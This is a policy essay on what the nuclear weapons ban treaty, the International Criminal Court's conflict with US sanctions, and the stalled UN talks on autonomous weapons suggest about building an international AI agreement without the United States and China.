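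The negotiating states adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it. Its parliament had pressed the government to attend, and the government said the text was incompatible with its NATO commitments. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force. Honduras became the fiftieth in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

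### What it prohibits and how a nuclear-armed state could join

Parties to the treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). They may not help anyone else do these things or let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory. The treaty does not allow reservations. It requires parties to help people under their jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing, and to take steps to clean up contaminated land.

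A nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can disarm first, join afterwards, and let an international authority verify that its weapons programme is gone. South Africa followed a similar order around 1990, dismantling its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Or it can join while it still has weapons, but it must then take them off operational status immediately and destroy them under international verification, following a legally binding plan with a deadline. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties set that deadline at ten years, which they can extend by up to five. A country that hosts another state's weapons has 90 days to have them removed.

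A nuclear-armed state that joins the treaty has to report on its progress to every meeting of the parties until it finishes disarming. The treaty also requires the parties to designate an authority to negotiate and verify the disarmament (text reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). In *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a preview of the treaty's first review conference, the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki (川崎, 2026) writes that the parties were still discussing who that should be nine years after the treaty's adoption. The delay has done no harm because no nuclear-armed state has applied to join, but one that did could not find out who would inspect its bases.

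### The parties

The treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it. Together they make up just over half of the world's countries. But membership has barely grown since March 2025, when the treaty already had 73 parties. Sweden and Switzerland voted for the text in 2017 but never signed it, and Sweden has since joined NATO.

The ban itself changed little for most parties, since they had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and many belong to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. The new duties are marginal, such as the prohibitions on hosting nuclear weapons and assisting banned activities. Ireland made violations of the treaty's prohibitions criminal offences in a 2019 law. No party has withdrawn, a better record than the landmine ban's, but staying was easier because no party relied on nuclear weapons for its defence, so worsening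 security did not make membership a greater sacrifice.

The treaty has mattered more to countries damaged by other countries' nuclear tests. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested for four decades, presided over the parties' 2025 meeting. Kiribati, the site of British and American tests, was a vice-president alongside Austria and Cambodia (United Nations, 2025). The treaty gave them an international forum where compensation and clean-up are standing agenda items, but it has not yet given them much money.

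Countries outside the treaty have argued about it but have not joined. Australia's Labor Party promised in 2018 to sign it in government, but has governed since 2022 without signing. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reports that Norway observed the parties' meetings in 2022 and 2023 and then stopped attending. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, opened the Oslo conference in 2013. In Japan, the debate has moved towards fewer restrictions. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (Kawasaki, 2026) describes calls to revise the country's long-standing refusal to let nuclear weapons onto its territory.

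### Investors and weapons makers

A bank in a country outside the treaty may still have its own reasons to avoid a product the treaty bans. In January 2018, six months after the vote in New York, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. The Netherlands had cast the only vote against the treaty, so this is a fairly clear example of the treaty affecting an institution whose government rejected it.

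It is harder to say how far the effect extends. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it continued to influence investors with almost 5 trillion (presumably dollars or euros) in assets. This is the campaign's own account of its work, and it covers advocacy as well as divestment, so the figure is not the amount withdrawn from weapons makers. Surveys by ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX show that the number of financial institutions with substantial investments in the industry fell from just over 300 in the survey of late 2022 to 260 in that of early 2025. Those 260 held shares and bonds worth about half a trillion dollars.

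Other funds excluded makers of nuclear weapons long before the treaty. Norway's government pension fund began doing so in the mid-2000s. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, European governments have been urging investors to put more money into defence. When the European Commission clarified its sustainable-finance rules in 2025, it counted landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons as prohibited weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Only three EU members, Austria, Ireland and Malta, are parties to the ban.

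This has barely affected the manufacturers. Governments buy the missiles and warheads with tax money, so a manufacturer that loses a pension fund as a shareholder still has its contracts.

### Arsenals and policies

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world had roughly 14,900 nuclear warheads when the treaty negotiations began and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The total fell because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads they had retired years earlier, not because of the treaty. Over the same period, China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile in March 2021, two months after the treaty entered into force.

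The last treaty in which the United States and Russia limited each other's strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. That November, the president of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told the ban treaty's parties that he expected the global nuclear stockpile to grow, allAfrica reported.

Supporters can point to changes in what governments say. The parties condemned all nuclear threats at their 2022 meeting in Vienna. Five months later the G20, which includes the United States, Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The parties may have contributed to that wording, but Russia's threats over Ukraine would be enough to explain it. Russia still widened the conditions for using its nuclear weapons two years later.

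The United States, Britain and France have also tried to stop the ban from gaining any legal force over them. The day it was adopted, they said they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it" and rejected any claim that it reflected or contributed to customary law. Their objections are probably enough to keep it from binding them, because they are so directly affected. Some defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty say the ban has weakened that treaty. At the treaty's 2026 review, delegates seldom acknowledged the ban, and the news agency IPS found only a few references to it in the draft outcome.

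ICAN's executive director, Melissa Parke, made a narrower claim in December 2026. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and that France was expanding compensation for victims of its tests, and said both governments knew the treaty's parties were about to discuss the issue. The timing suggests a connection, but British veterans had campaigned for decades, and France has had a compensation law since 2010. Even if Parke is right, the treaty influenced how two nuclear powers treat victims of past tests but did not change their current arsenals.

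### The first Review Conference

The parties held their first Review Conference at UN headquarters from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with South Africa's Xolisa Mabhongo presiding. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Consensus was easy to reach because every state that could block a decision already supported the ban.

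The main practical result was a UN-managed programme that will match communities harmed by nuclear explosions with offers of help from governments, charities and others. The parties put off the harder decision to set up an international trust fund. A special committee will work out how to run and finance one, 洞口 (2026) reported in *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに*, an article for the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Funding it is difficult because the governments that carried out the nuclear tests are outside the treaty, and many of the parties are poor. The parties next meet in November 2028, with Indonesia presiding.

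In their declaration, the parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (*1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, Jiji Press, 2026). They also warned about AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Japan stayed away, and campaigners saw no Norwegian delegation at the opening. Australia planned to send the deputy speaker of its lower house as an observer. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, puts attendance at almost 150 countries by adding 75 parties, 26 signatories and 46 observers. This is probably too high, because it assumes that every party and signatory came. It may also count some signatories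 twice, since they attend these meetings as observers.

### A ban that all its targets refuse

The nuclear ban treaty is the closest precedent for an AI agreement without the United States and China. It shows that countries can write a treaty even if every state it targets refuses to take part. Those states' absence may even help, since they are the most likely to weaken the text. The core group got its mandate by majority vote, finished a near-absolute ban in a few weeks and brought it into force in three and a half years.

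The absence of the nuclear-armed states limited the treaty's effect after it was adopted. The treaty has had visible effects only where someone who accepted the ban already controlled what had to change, as a pension fund controls its shares and a parliament its criminal law. The parties controlled almost nothing that a nuclear weapons programme needs. The treaty's rule against hosting another country's nuclear weapons could have affected the American bombs stationed in Europe, because a host can order them out. But Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye, the countries generally thought to host them, all stayed outside the treaty. A rule about foreign-owned data centres in an AI agreement would fail in the same way if the countries with the data centres did not join.

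The likely AI coalition looks different from the nuclear ban's membership. Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa are parties to the ban and signed the September 2026 Call on frontier AI. But 11 of the 20 countries on the Call's first list belong to NATO, and none of those 11 has joined the ban. An AI treaty that kept them would start with richer members than the ban has, and they would have more to withhold. But when these governments last had to choose between a ban and their alliance with Washington, they chose the alliance.

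Financial pressure might also work better on AI than it has on nuclear weapons. Taxpayers fund warheads whatever investors think, whereas frontier AI companies need private capital and paying customers, many of them in middle powers. A treaty that made some kinds of AI development unlawful in 40 countries could therefore raise a company's costs in a way that the nuclear ban never did for a missile manufacturer. Stigma alone is unlikely to be enough. After seven decades of public horror at nuclear weapons and nearly ten years of added stigma from the ban, the nuclear-armed states are expanding their arsenals.

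## How has the International Criminal Court fared against superpower opposition?

The founders of the International Criminal Court had more legal power to draw on than the parties to the nuclear ban. Every state can prosecute crimes committed on its own soil, and the founders delegated that power to a shared court in The Hague. Since 2002 the court has been able to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. It can try American and Chinese citizens for such crimes committed in member countries, even though neither the United States nor China has joined. The court has not publicly charged a citizen of either country. But it has investigated American conduct in Afghanistan and issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and in October 2026 the United States imposed financial sanctions on the whole court.

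### The Rome conference

In 1994 the UN's legal drafting body, the International Law Commission, proposed a modest court. States could join it and still choose which crimes it could try, and the Security Council could keep it out of most conflicts on the Council's agenda. A caucus known as the like-minded group wanted a stronger court, with automatic jurisdiction over every country that joined and a prosecutor who could open cases without the Council's permission. The group had about 60 members when the final negotiation opened in Rome on 15 June 1998, including Canada, Norway, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and South Africa. Many of them had just finished negotiating the landmine treaty. Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council to join the group, which it did after its change of government in 1997.

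The 160 governments in Rome had five weeks to negotiate a draft with some 1,400 disputed passages. By the last week, they had not agreed on whose consent the court would need. South Korea proposed that the court could act if any one of four states had accepted its jurisdiction: the state where the crime happened, the suspect's state, the victim's state, or the state holding the suspect. The United States wanted to require the consent of the suspect's country, except where the Security Council had referred the case.

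Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the main committee, stopped trying to settle the disputes one at a time. Early on 17 July, the final day, he circulated a complete text for governments to accept or reject as a whole. It kept only two of South Korea's four links, territory and the suspect's nationality. France got a clause letting a new member exclude war crimes for seven years. The Security Council could suspend a case for a year at a time, but only by a vote, so a single permanent member could not block a prosecution.

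That evening the United States proposed an amendment to restore its consent rule. Norway moved that the conference take no action on it, and the motion passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The conference then adopted the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference did not record how each country voted, but the United States, China and Israel said they had voted against. Like the Mine Ban Treaty, the statute forbids reservations, and it took under four years to reach the 60 ratifications it needed.

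The late package worked because Kirsch gave reluctant governments some of what they wanted and left no time to reopen the rest. He also gave up more than the American delegation later acknowledged. He dropped the part of South Korea's proposal that would have let any member hand over a suspect it caught, wherever the crime had taken place.

### Jurisdiction over citizens of non-parties

Under Article 12 of the statute, the court can act if either the country where the crime took place or the suspect's own country is a party. Afghanistan joined in 2003, so if an American interrogator tortured a prisoner in Kabul the following year, the court could issue a warrant for him, and every member country he later visited would have to arrest him. If he had done the same in Iraq, which is not a party, the court would normally have had no jurisdiction. The court must also leave a case alone if a national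 authority is genuinely investigating it, so the United States could have kept the interrogator out of The Hague by prosecuting him at home.

The American objection is that no state has to submit to an international tribunal it has not accepted, a position the Vienna Convention's rule on non-parties supports. The lawyer Marc Weller sets out the reply in EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026). The court tries people, not states. Any country may already try foreigners for crimes committed on its territory, and for the gravest crimes committed anywhere. If each country has this power alone, several should be able to assign it to a joint court. Just Security's *The State Department’s Campaign Against the ICC Rests on a Misunderstanding* adds that the United States relies on the same territorial principle when it prosecutes foreigners for crimes on American soil.

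The argument that member states gave the International Criminal Court their own power to try foreigners is convincing when the accused is an ordinary soldier. It is weaker for presidents and prime ministers, because foreign national courts generally cannot try them while they are in office, and it is hard to see how members could transfer a power they do not have. The court's judges have held that this immunity does not apply before an international court, but several member governments are not persuaded.

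The court has also had to decide how much of a crime must happen on a member's territory. In 2018 its judges ruled that they had jurisdiction over the expulsion of the Rohingya minority from Myanmar, a non-member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, a member. They added that the court's founders, like the UN's, had created an institution whose existence even non-members had to recognise. Weller calls this argument "somewhat daring". Two years later, the prosecutor declined to pursue a complaint about China's treatment of the Uyghurs because nearly all the alleged crimes had taken place inside China.

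### American countermeasures from 2002 to 2021

President Clinton authorised signing the statute on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature, but never sent it to the Senate. In May 2002 George W. Bush's administration told the UN that the United States did not intend to join and had no obligations from having signed.

Three months later Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act. It barred most US cooperation with the court and authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans detained by the court, which led critics to call it the Hague Invasion Act. It also cut military aid to members of the court. NATO countries and some other allies, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, were exempt, and other governments could keep the aid by signing a bilateral agreement never to surrender Americans to the court. More than a hundred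 such agreements followed, according to *The ICC Has Real Flaws* by John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser from 2005 to 2009. In July 2003 Washington suspended military aid to about 35 countries that had not signed, and Congress later put some economic aid at risk too.

Many governments gave way, but the political scientist Judith Kelley found in a 2007 study that those with a stronger record on the rule of law, and a stronger attachment to the court, were more likely to refuse. The cuts damaged American policy. US commanders complained that China was offering to train Latin American armies that had lost American programmes. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said that withholding counterterrorism money from allies was like "shooting ourselves in the foot". Bush waived many of the restrictions, and by early 2008 Congress had repealed the cuts in military aid, which had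 not caused any country to leave the court.

The United States later cooperated with the court in some cases. In March 2005 it let the Security Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the court, and it afterward offered to assist the investigation. Under President Obama, American officials helped transfer two wanted commanders to The Hague, Bosco Ntaganda from the Congo and Dominic Ongwen of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and the court convicted both.

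The conflict resumed over Afghanistan. In April 2019 the United States revoked the visa of the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, who had asked to investigate alleged crimes by all sides, including American forces. A week later judges refused her request, partly because they expected little cooperation. Appeal judges reversed the decision in March 2020, and President Trump authorised sanctions that June. In September his government imposed them on Bensouda and a senior colleague, freezing any assets they had in the United States.

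President Biden lifted the sanctions in April 2021. Five months later the new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State and give American conduct lower priority. He cited limited resources, and no sanctions were in force at the time. Still, the United States got the result it had wanted, and the court has taken no public action against Americans since.

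### The sanctions of 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the court issued a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza. Israel is not a party, but the court treats Palestine as one. Trump signed a new sanctions order on 6 February 2025, and Khan was the first target. In August 2026 the Washington Examiner's *ICC condemns Rubio’s sanctions targeting court president and prosecutor* (2026) reported that, by the court's count, those sanctioned so far included nine of its 18 judges and both deputy prosecutors.

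In July the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a campaign to dismantle the court. His department planned to urge members to withdraw and to press countries that benefit from the American "security umbrella", according to the Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s Threat to Dismantle the International Criminal Court Is Doomed to Fail*. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself. A temporary licence lets companies continue or wind down their dealings with it until 7 April 2027. Jimenez Martinez (2026) writes in *Regret Is Not a Defence* that the State Department has presented those months as time for members to address American concerns. Lee (2026) reported in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* that Rubio said he expected allies to join in and that the campaign would otherwise continue "piece by piece".

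These measures can do so much damage because the court depends on American companies and on banks that need access to dollars. Americans cannot legally deal with anyone on the sanctions list. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order Imposing Sanctions* explains that a foreign company that gives "material support" to a listed person risks being listed too. European banks have therefore become wary of customers they can legally serve under European law. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde in 2025 that he had lost the use of his bank cards and of accounts with several American companies, although he lives and works in Europe.

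The court was also vulnerable because it relied on American software. Microsoft reportedly cancelled Khan's email account after the first sanctions, according to Just Security's *Why the Trump Administration is Pushing States to Quit the ICC*, though the company has denied cutting off services to the court as a whole. The court then began replacing Microsoft's office software with a European product. The October sanctions threaten its use of the software it has not yet replaced. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish report, says these sanctions seriously hamper daily work by blocking Microsoft's services. The researchers interviewed for the report thought the sanctions might finally push Europe to reduce its dependence on American technology.

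The damage has spread beyond the court. ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026) reports that a partner organisation pulled out of a project to provide medical care to victims, delaying the project by more than a year. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) explains that the court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because the sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept court officials, campaigners and some delegates away.

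### How the members responded

Canada, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom objected jointly to the October sanctions, but so far they have been more willing to issue statements than to take countermeasures. The EU has a blocking statute, a law that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister called the statute the "nuclear option". In early November, Reboul was still urging the European Commission to activate it for the court (*The Clock Is Ticking*, 2026). The law would give a bank a legal reason to keep serving a judge, but it could not protect the bank from losing its American business.

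Japan pays more of the court's budget than any other member, and the court's president, Tomoko Akane, is Japanese. When the United States sanctioned her in August, a Japanese spokesman called the measures "very unfortunate" (ABC News' *ICC slams US decision to sanction court's president, prosecution lawyer*).

The main American demand has barely changed since Rome. The United States wants the court's powers to cover only members' nationals (van den Berg (2026), in *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). Some diplomats were privately willing to "clarify" whether the court could prosecute sitting leaders of non-members. On 7 December all 125 members approved a contact group of up to 11 states to talk to Washington, but they did not adopt the American demands (van den Berg (2026), in *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). The members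 have not changed the court's law so far, and four months remain before the licence expires.

Seven countries announced withdrawals in the year before the meeting, and Chad cited the United States. Only Burundi and the Philippines have completed the one-year withdrawal process, both after the prosecutor had begun examining their governments. Before Rubio's campaign began, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which are close to Russia, had already signalled that they would leave. The ten countries that pay about 70% of the court's budget have all stayed.

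### What the court has achieved

In its first 23 years, to the end of 2025, the court convicted nine people of atrocity crimes, all committed in African countries. None of the nine was a head of state. Its most prominent defendant, the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, is in The Hague because Philippine authorities arrested him in March 2025, after his successor's alliance with the Duterte family collapsed.

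The court has no police and depends on its members for arrests. South Africa and Jordan, among others, let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visit and leave despite a warrant. Mongolia received Vladimir Putin in 2024, and Hungary received Netanyahu in 2025. Warrants can still deter travel, though. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in South Africa, which would have had a duty to arrest him.

Counts of arrests and convictions don't show whether the court deters killings. In the best-known study of deterrence, published in 2016, Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons used data on countries with civil wars between 1989 and 2011 to test whether governments and rebel groups deliberately killed fewer civilians when the court had jurisdiction and showed that it would use it. Governments that had ratified the Rome Statute killed fewer, and investigations and other action by the court were also associated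 with restraint. Among rebels, the effect was weaker and largely limited to groups that wanted recognition as legitimate. Jo and Simmons think that fear of social disgrace matters as well as fear of prison.

Governments planning a massacre are less likely to ratify the court's treaty, which makes it difficult to tell whether membership itself reduces abuses. Benjamin Appel tried to address this in 2018 by comparing ratifiers with otherwise similar countries, and still found fewer abuses among the ratifiers. But Alyssa Prorok found in 2017 that civil wars were less likely to end while the court was actively involved, particularly where leaders had little to fear from courts at home, since a leader facing trial has a reason to keep fighting. On balance, the court probably restrains some member governments.

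None of these studies shows that the court restrains a superpower. In January 2026 American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although Venezuela was then a member of the court, which had jurisdiction over any war crimes committed there.

Bower compared the court with the landmine ban and found its influence on non-parties weaker, though more resilient than many had expected. He describes a "mutual accommodation", in which outsiders limited the court but lost some freedom of action by engaging with it. The conduct of both sides supports this. When members added the crime of aggression in 2010, they exempted the nationals of non-parties. The United States welcomed the warrant against Putin, which rests on the same territorial rule that it rejects for Americans. Bower wrote before the sanctions on the whole court, which are hard to describe as accommodation. His explanation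 for why the court has less influence than the landmine ban has held up better. The court cannot work without help from states, so powerful countries have more ways to obstruct it.

### Two lessons for an AI agreement

The first lesson is that a treaty can have power over companies and people whose governments reject it when they operate on a member's territory. AI regulators would have an easier legal case than the court, because each country would apply its own law to the data centres on its soil. But just as the court could not investigate what China did inside China, members of an AI treaty would have no territorial claim over a model trained in Texas.

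The second lesson is that using this power invites retaliation, which can fall on individual officials and member countries as well as the institution. Congress spared NATO members, Japan and South Korea from the aid cuts of 2002, but Rubio's campaign makes no such exception for allies. *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) cites the scholar Benjamin Thorne's suggestion that Washington may regard the court as an "institutional pilot", which would make other international bodies possible targets.

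An AI inspectorate would be even more exposed than the court if it used American cloud services to examine American models. Its founders could reduce the risk by arranging non-dollar payments and computing outside American control before the first inspection. The court started replacing its American software only after the sanctions began.

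## Why have talks on autonomous weapons not yet produced a treaty?

Autonomous weapons are the only use of AI on which middle powers have already sought a treaty. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum that decides by consensus and that produced the weak landmine protocol of 1996. In November 2026, supporters of a treaty tried and failed to open negotiations.

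An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone steered by a pilot over video is not autonomous, because the pilot chooses what to hit. It becomes autonomous if it loses its radio link and its software picks out a vehicle and attacks it. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades and don't want to give them up, so most treaty proposals would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

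When the talks began, the weapons that worried people were largely hypothetical. Armed forces have since used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones that can strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

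### Thirteen years under the consensus rule

The members of the CCW agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW was a sensible place to start because the main military powers were already members. It is a 1980 framework convention to which members can add protocols on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread, and the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) cites it as evidence that early action works.

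The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and its 128 parties have not adopted a protocol since 2003. Its December 2021 review conference ended without a conclusive agreement after eight years of talks (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). An expert group was then given until the end of 2026 to draft a "set of elements" for an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding.

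Meanwhile, Austria and ten other countries took the issue to the UN General Assembly. Austria's ambassador, Kmentt (2026), explained that many countries, particularly in South-East Asia, do not belong to the CCW, although the weapons could affect all of them. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), in December 2023, and others with the same title in 2024 and 2025.

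| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect governments' views | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | Governments should hold informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | The CCW should finish its draft elements, with a view to negotiations | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026 (committee vote) | The CCW should advance to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 |

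The New York talks were the first on the subject open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. But the states in these majorities gave up little by voting yes, because none of the resolutions opened treaty negotiations. The Assembly kept sending that decision back to a forum where opponents could block it.

The expert group agreed on its elements early on 5 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), they include a description of the weapons, a statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final text does not mention design and development, ethics, or whether a system's behaviour should be predictable and explainable. It also covers only international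 humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), not the human rights law that governs policing.

### The November review conference

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft due that year (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks (Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his reports are the most detailed public account of the talks.

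When the conference met on 16 November, a clear majority supported having a protocol by 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed alternatives to every important word, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate".

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the supporters then gave way in stages through Friday night. They first replaced the protocol with an instrument that would have both binding and non-binding provisions and was presumed to be a protocol, then dropped that presumption. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"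 and the reference had been removed.

The conference gave experts until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road". The new mandate is a small advance, since the experts are now supposed to produce an instrument, not just its elements. But any party can still insist in 2028 that the result be voluntary.

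### Who resisted, and on what grounds

Russia was the most obstructive country at the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia was deliberately filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for a compromise. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

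The United States prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law, as Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports. That law forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it doesn't specify how much control a person must keep over a machine that makes the distinction. The treaty's supporters want to settle that question. The United States also wants a military advantage. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States had not opposed the Assembly's 2024 resolution, but in October 2026 it voted no with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

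China was more flexible. It abstained in 2023 and 2024, and the Guardian listed it in November among the states willing to accept a new protocol. It might be conceding little. In 2018 China said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. Its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off after launch, and few commanders would want such a weapon.

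The Guardian also named Japan, South Korea, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law. This is surprising for France and Germany, which had joined a 50-state call for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reports that they were also among the states that declared the draft rules ready for negotiation in 2025. They may have wanted negotiations but been willing to accept a voluntary text. Britain's resistance is more consistent with its earlier position, since it joined neither statement.

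### Why the supporters have not left

The landmine coalition left the CCW about five months after it produced a disappointing protocol. Conditions looked similar after the CCW talks on autonomous weapons failed in December 2021. Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners thought a separate process might be necessary, and that ministers from Austria and New Zealand had called for new international law, but no government set a date and city for separate talks.

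One reason is that talks in the CCW kept making just enough progress to justify another round. A government that left the talks in 2024 would have abandoned a draft still in development, two years before a decision on negotiations. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had also set 2026 as the target for a binding agreement, which encouraged governments to wait for the review conference.

Russia's war in Ukraine also made some European governments less willing to limit their own weapons. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). All but Ukraine have since left the Mine Ban Treaty, which came out of the Ottawa Process, so anyone proposing a new Ottawa Process would have had to recruit European governments while that treaty was losing members in Europe.

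Support for a treaty is also narrower than the Assembly votes suggest. In September, 76 states backed starting negotiations, and midway through the November conference the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Some of these states would probably refuse to negotiate without the military powers. But the General Assembly opened the nuclear ban talks with only 113 votes, so the treaty's supporters might find enough votes if some governments were prepared to lead.

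### The choice between staying and leaving

The main argument for staying in the talks is that rules on weapons do most good when the armies that use those weapons accept them. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wants rules that also assure states that restraint will not harm their legitimate security interests (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Military powers are unlikely to trust such an assurance if they did not help write it. On the last day, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise because leaving with no deal would be "terrible for the world", even though Brazil had asked for much more. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

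Campaigners argue for moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026)). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. A separate process could also produce a stronger text. The CCW's 2025 draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and Article 36, a British disarmament group, considers such a ban critical for protecting civilians.

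A third option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties have the UN convene a conference to negotiate a protocol. Every state may attend. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the threshold at 65 parties, and 70 already supported negotiations in September, so they could call the conference over Russian and American objections. However, Article 8 does not say how the conference would vote, so its first dispute would probably be over whether to keep the consensus rule.

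The November result strengthened the case for leaving the current forum. Russia and the United States took part throughout and won concessions, but neither promised to accept binding rules in return. The drawback of leaving is that China and Ukraine, which have shown some interest in a protocol, might not follow the talks elsewhere. But if supporters of a treaty wait until 2028, armies will have two more years to buy these weapons and plan around them, and more governments will have something to lose from a ban.

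In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert talks, warned that some countries might pursue a treaty outside the CCW if its members failed to agree (Al-Monitor (2026)). By the start of December, no country had publicly offered to host negotiations for one.

### Weapons and frontier AI

The most useful lesson for frontier AI is to settle the voting rule before the agenda. Russia builds none of the leading models, yet in a consensus forum it could block rules on them as easily as it blocked rules on autonomous weapons. Britain's plan to take AI standards to the G20 in 2027 has the same weakness, because the G20 works by consensus and Russia is a member.

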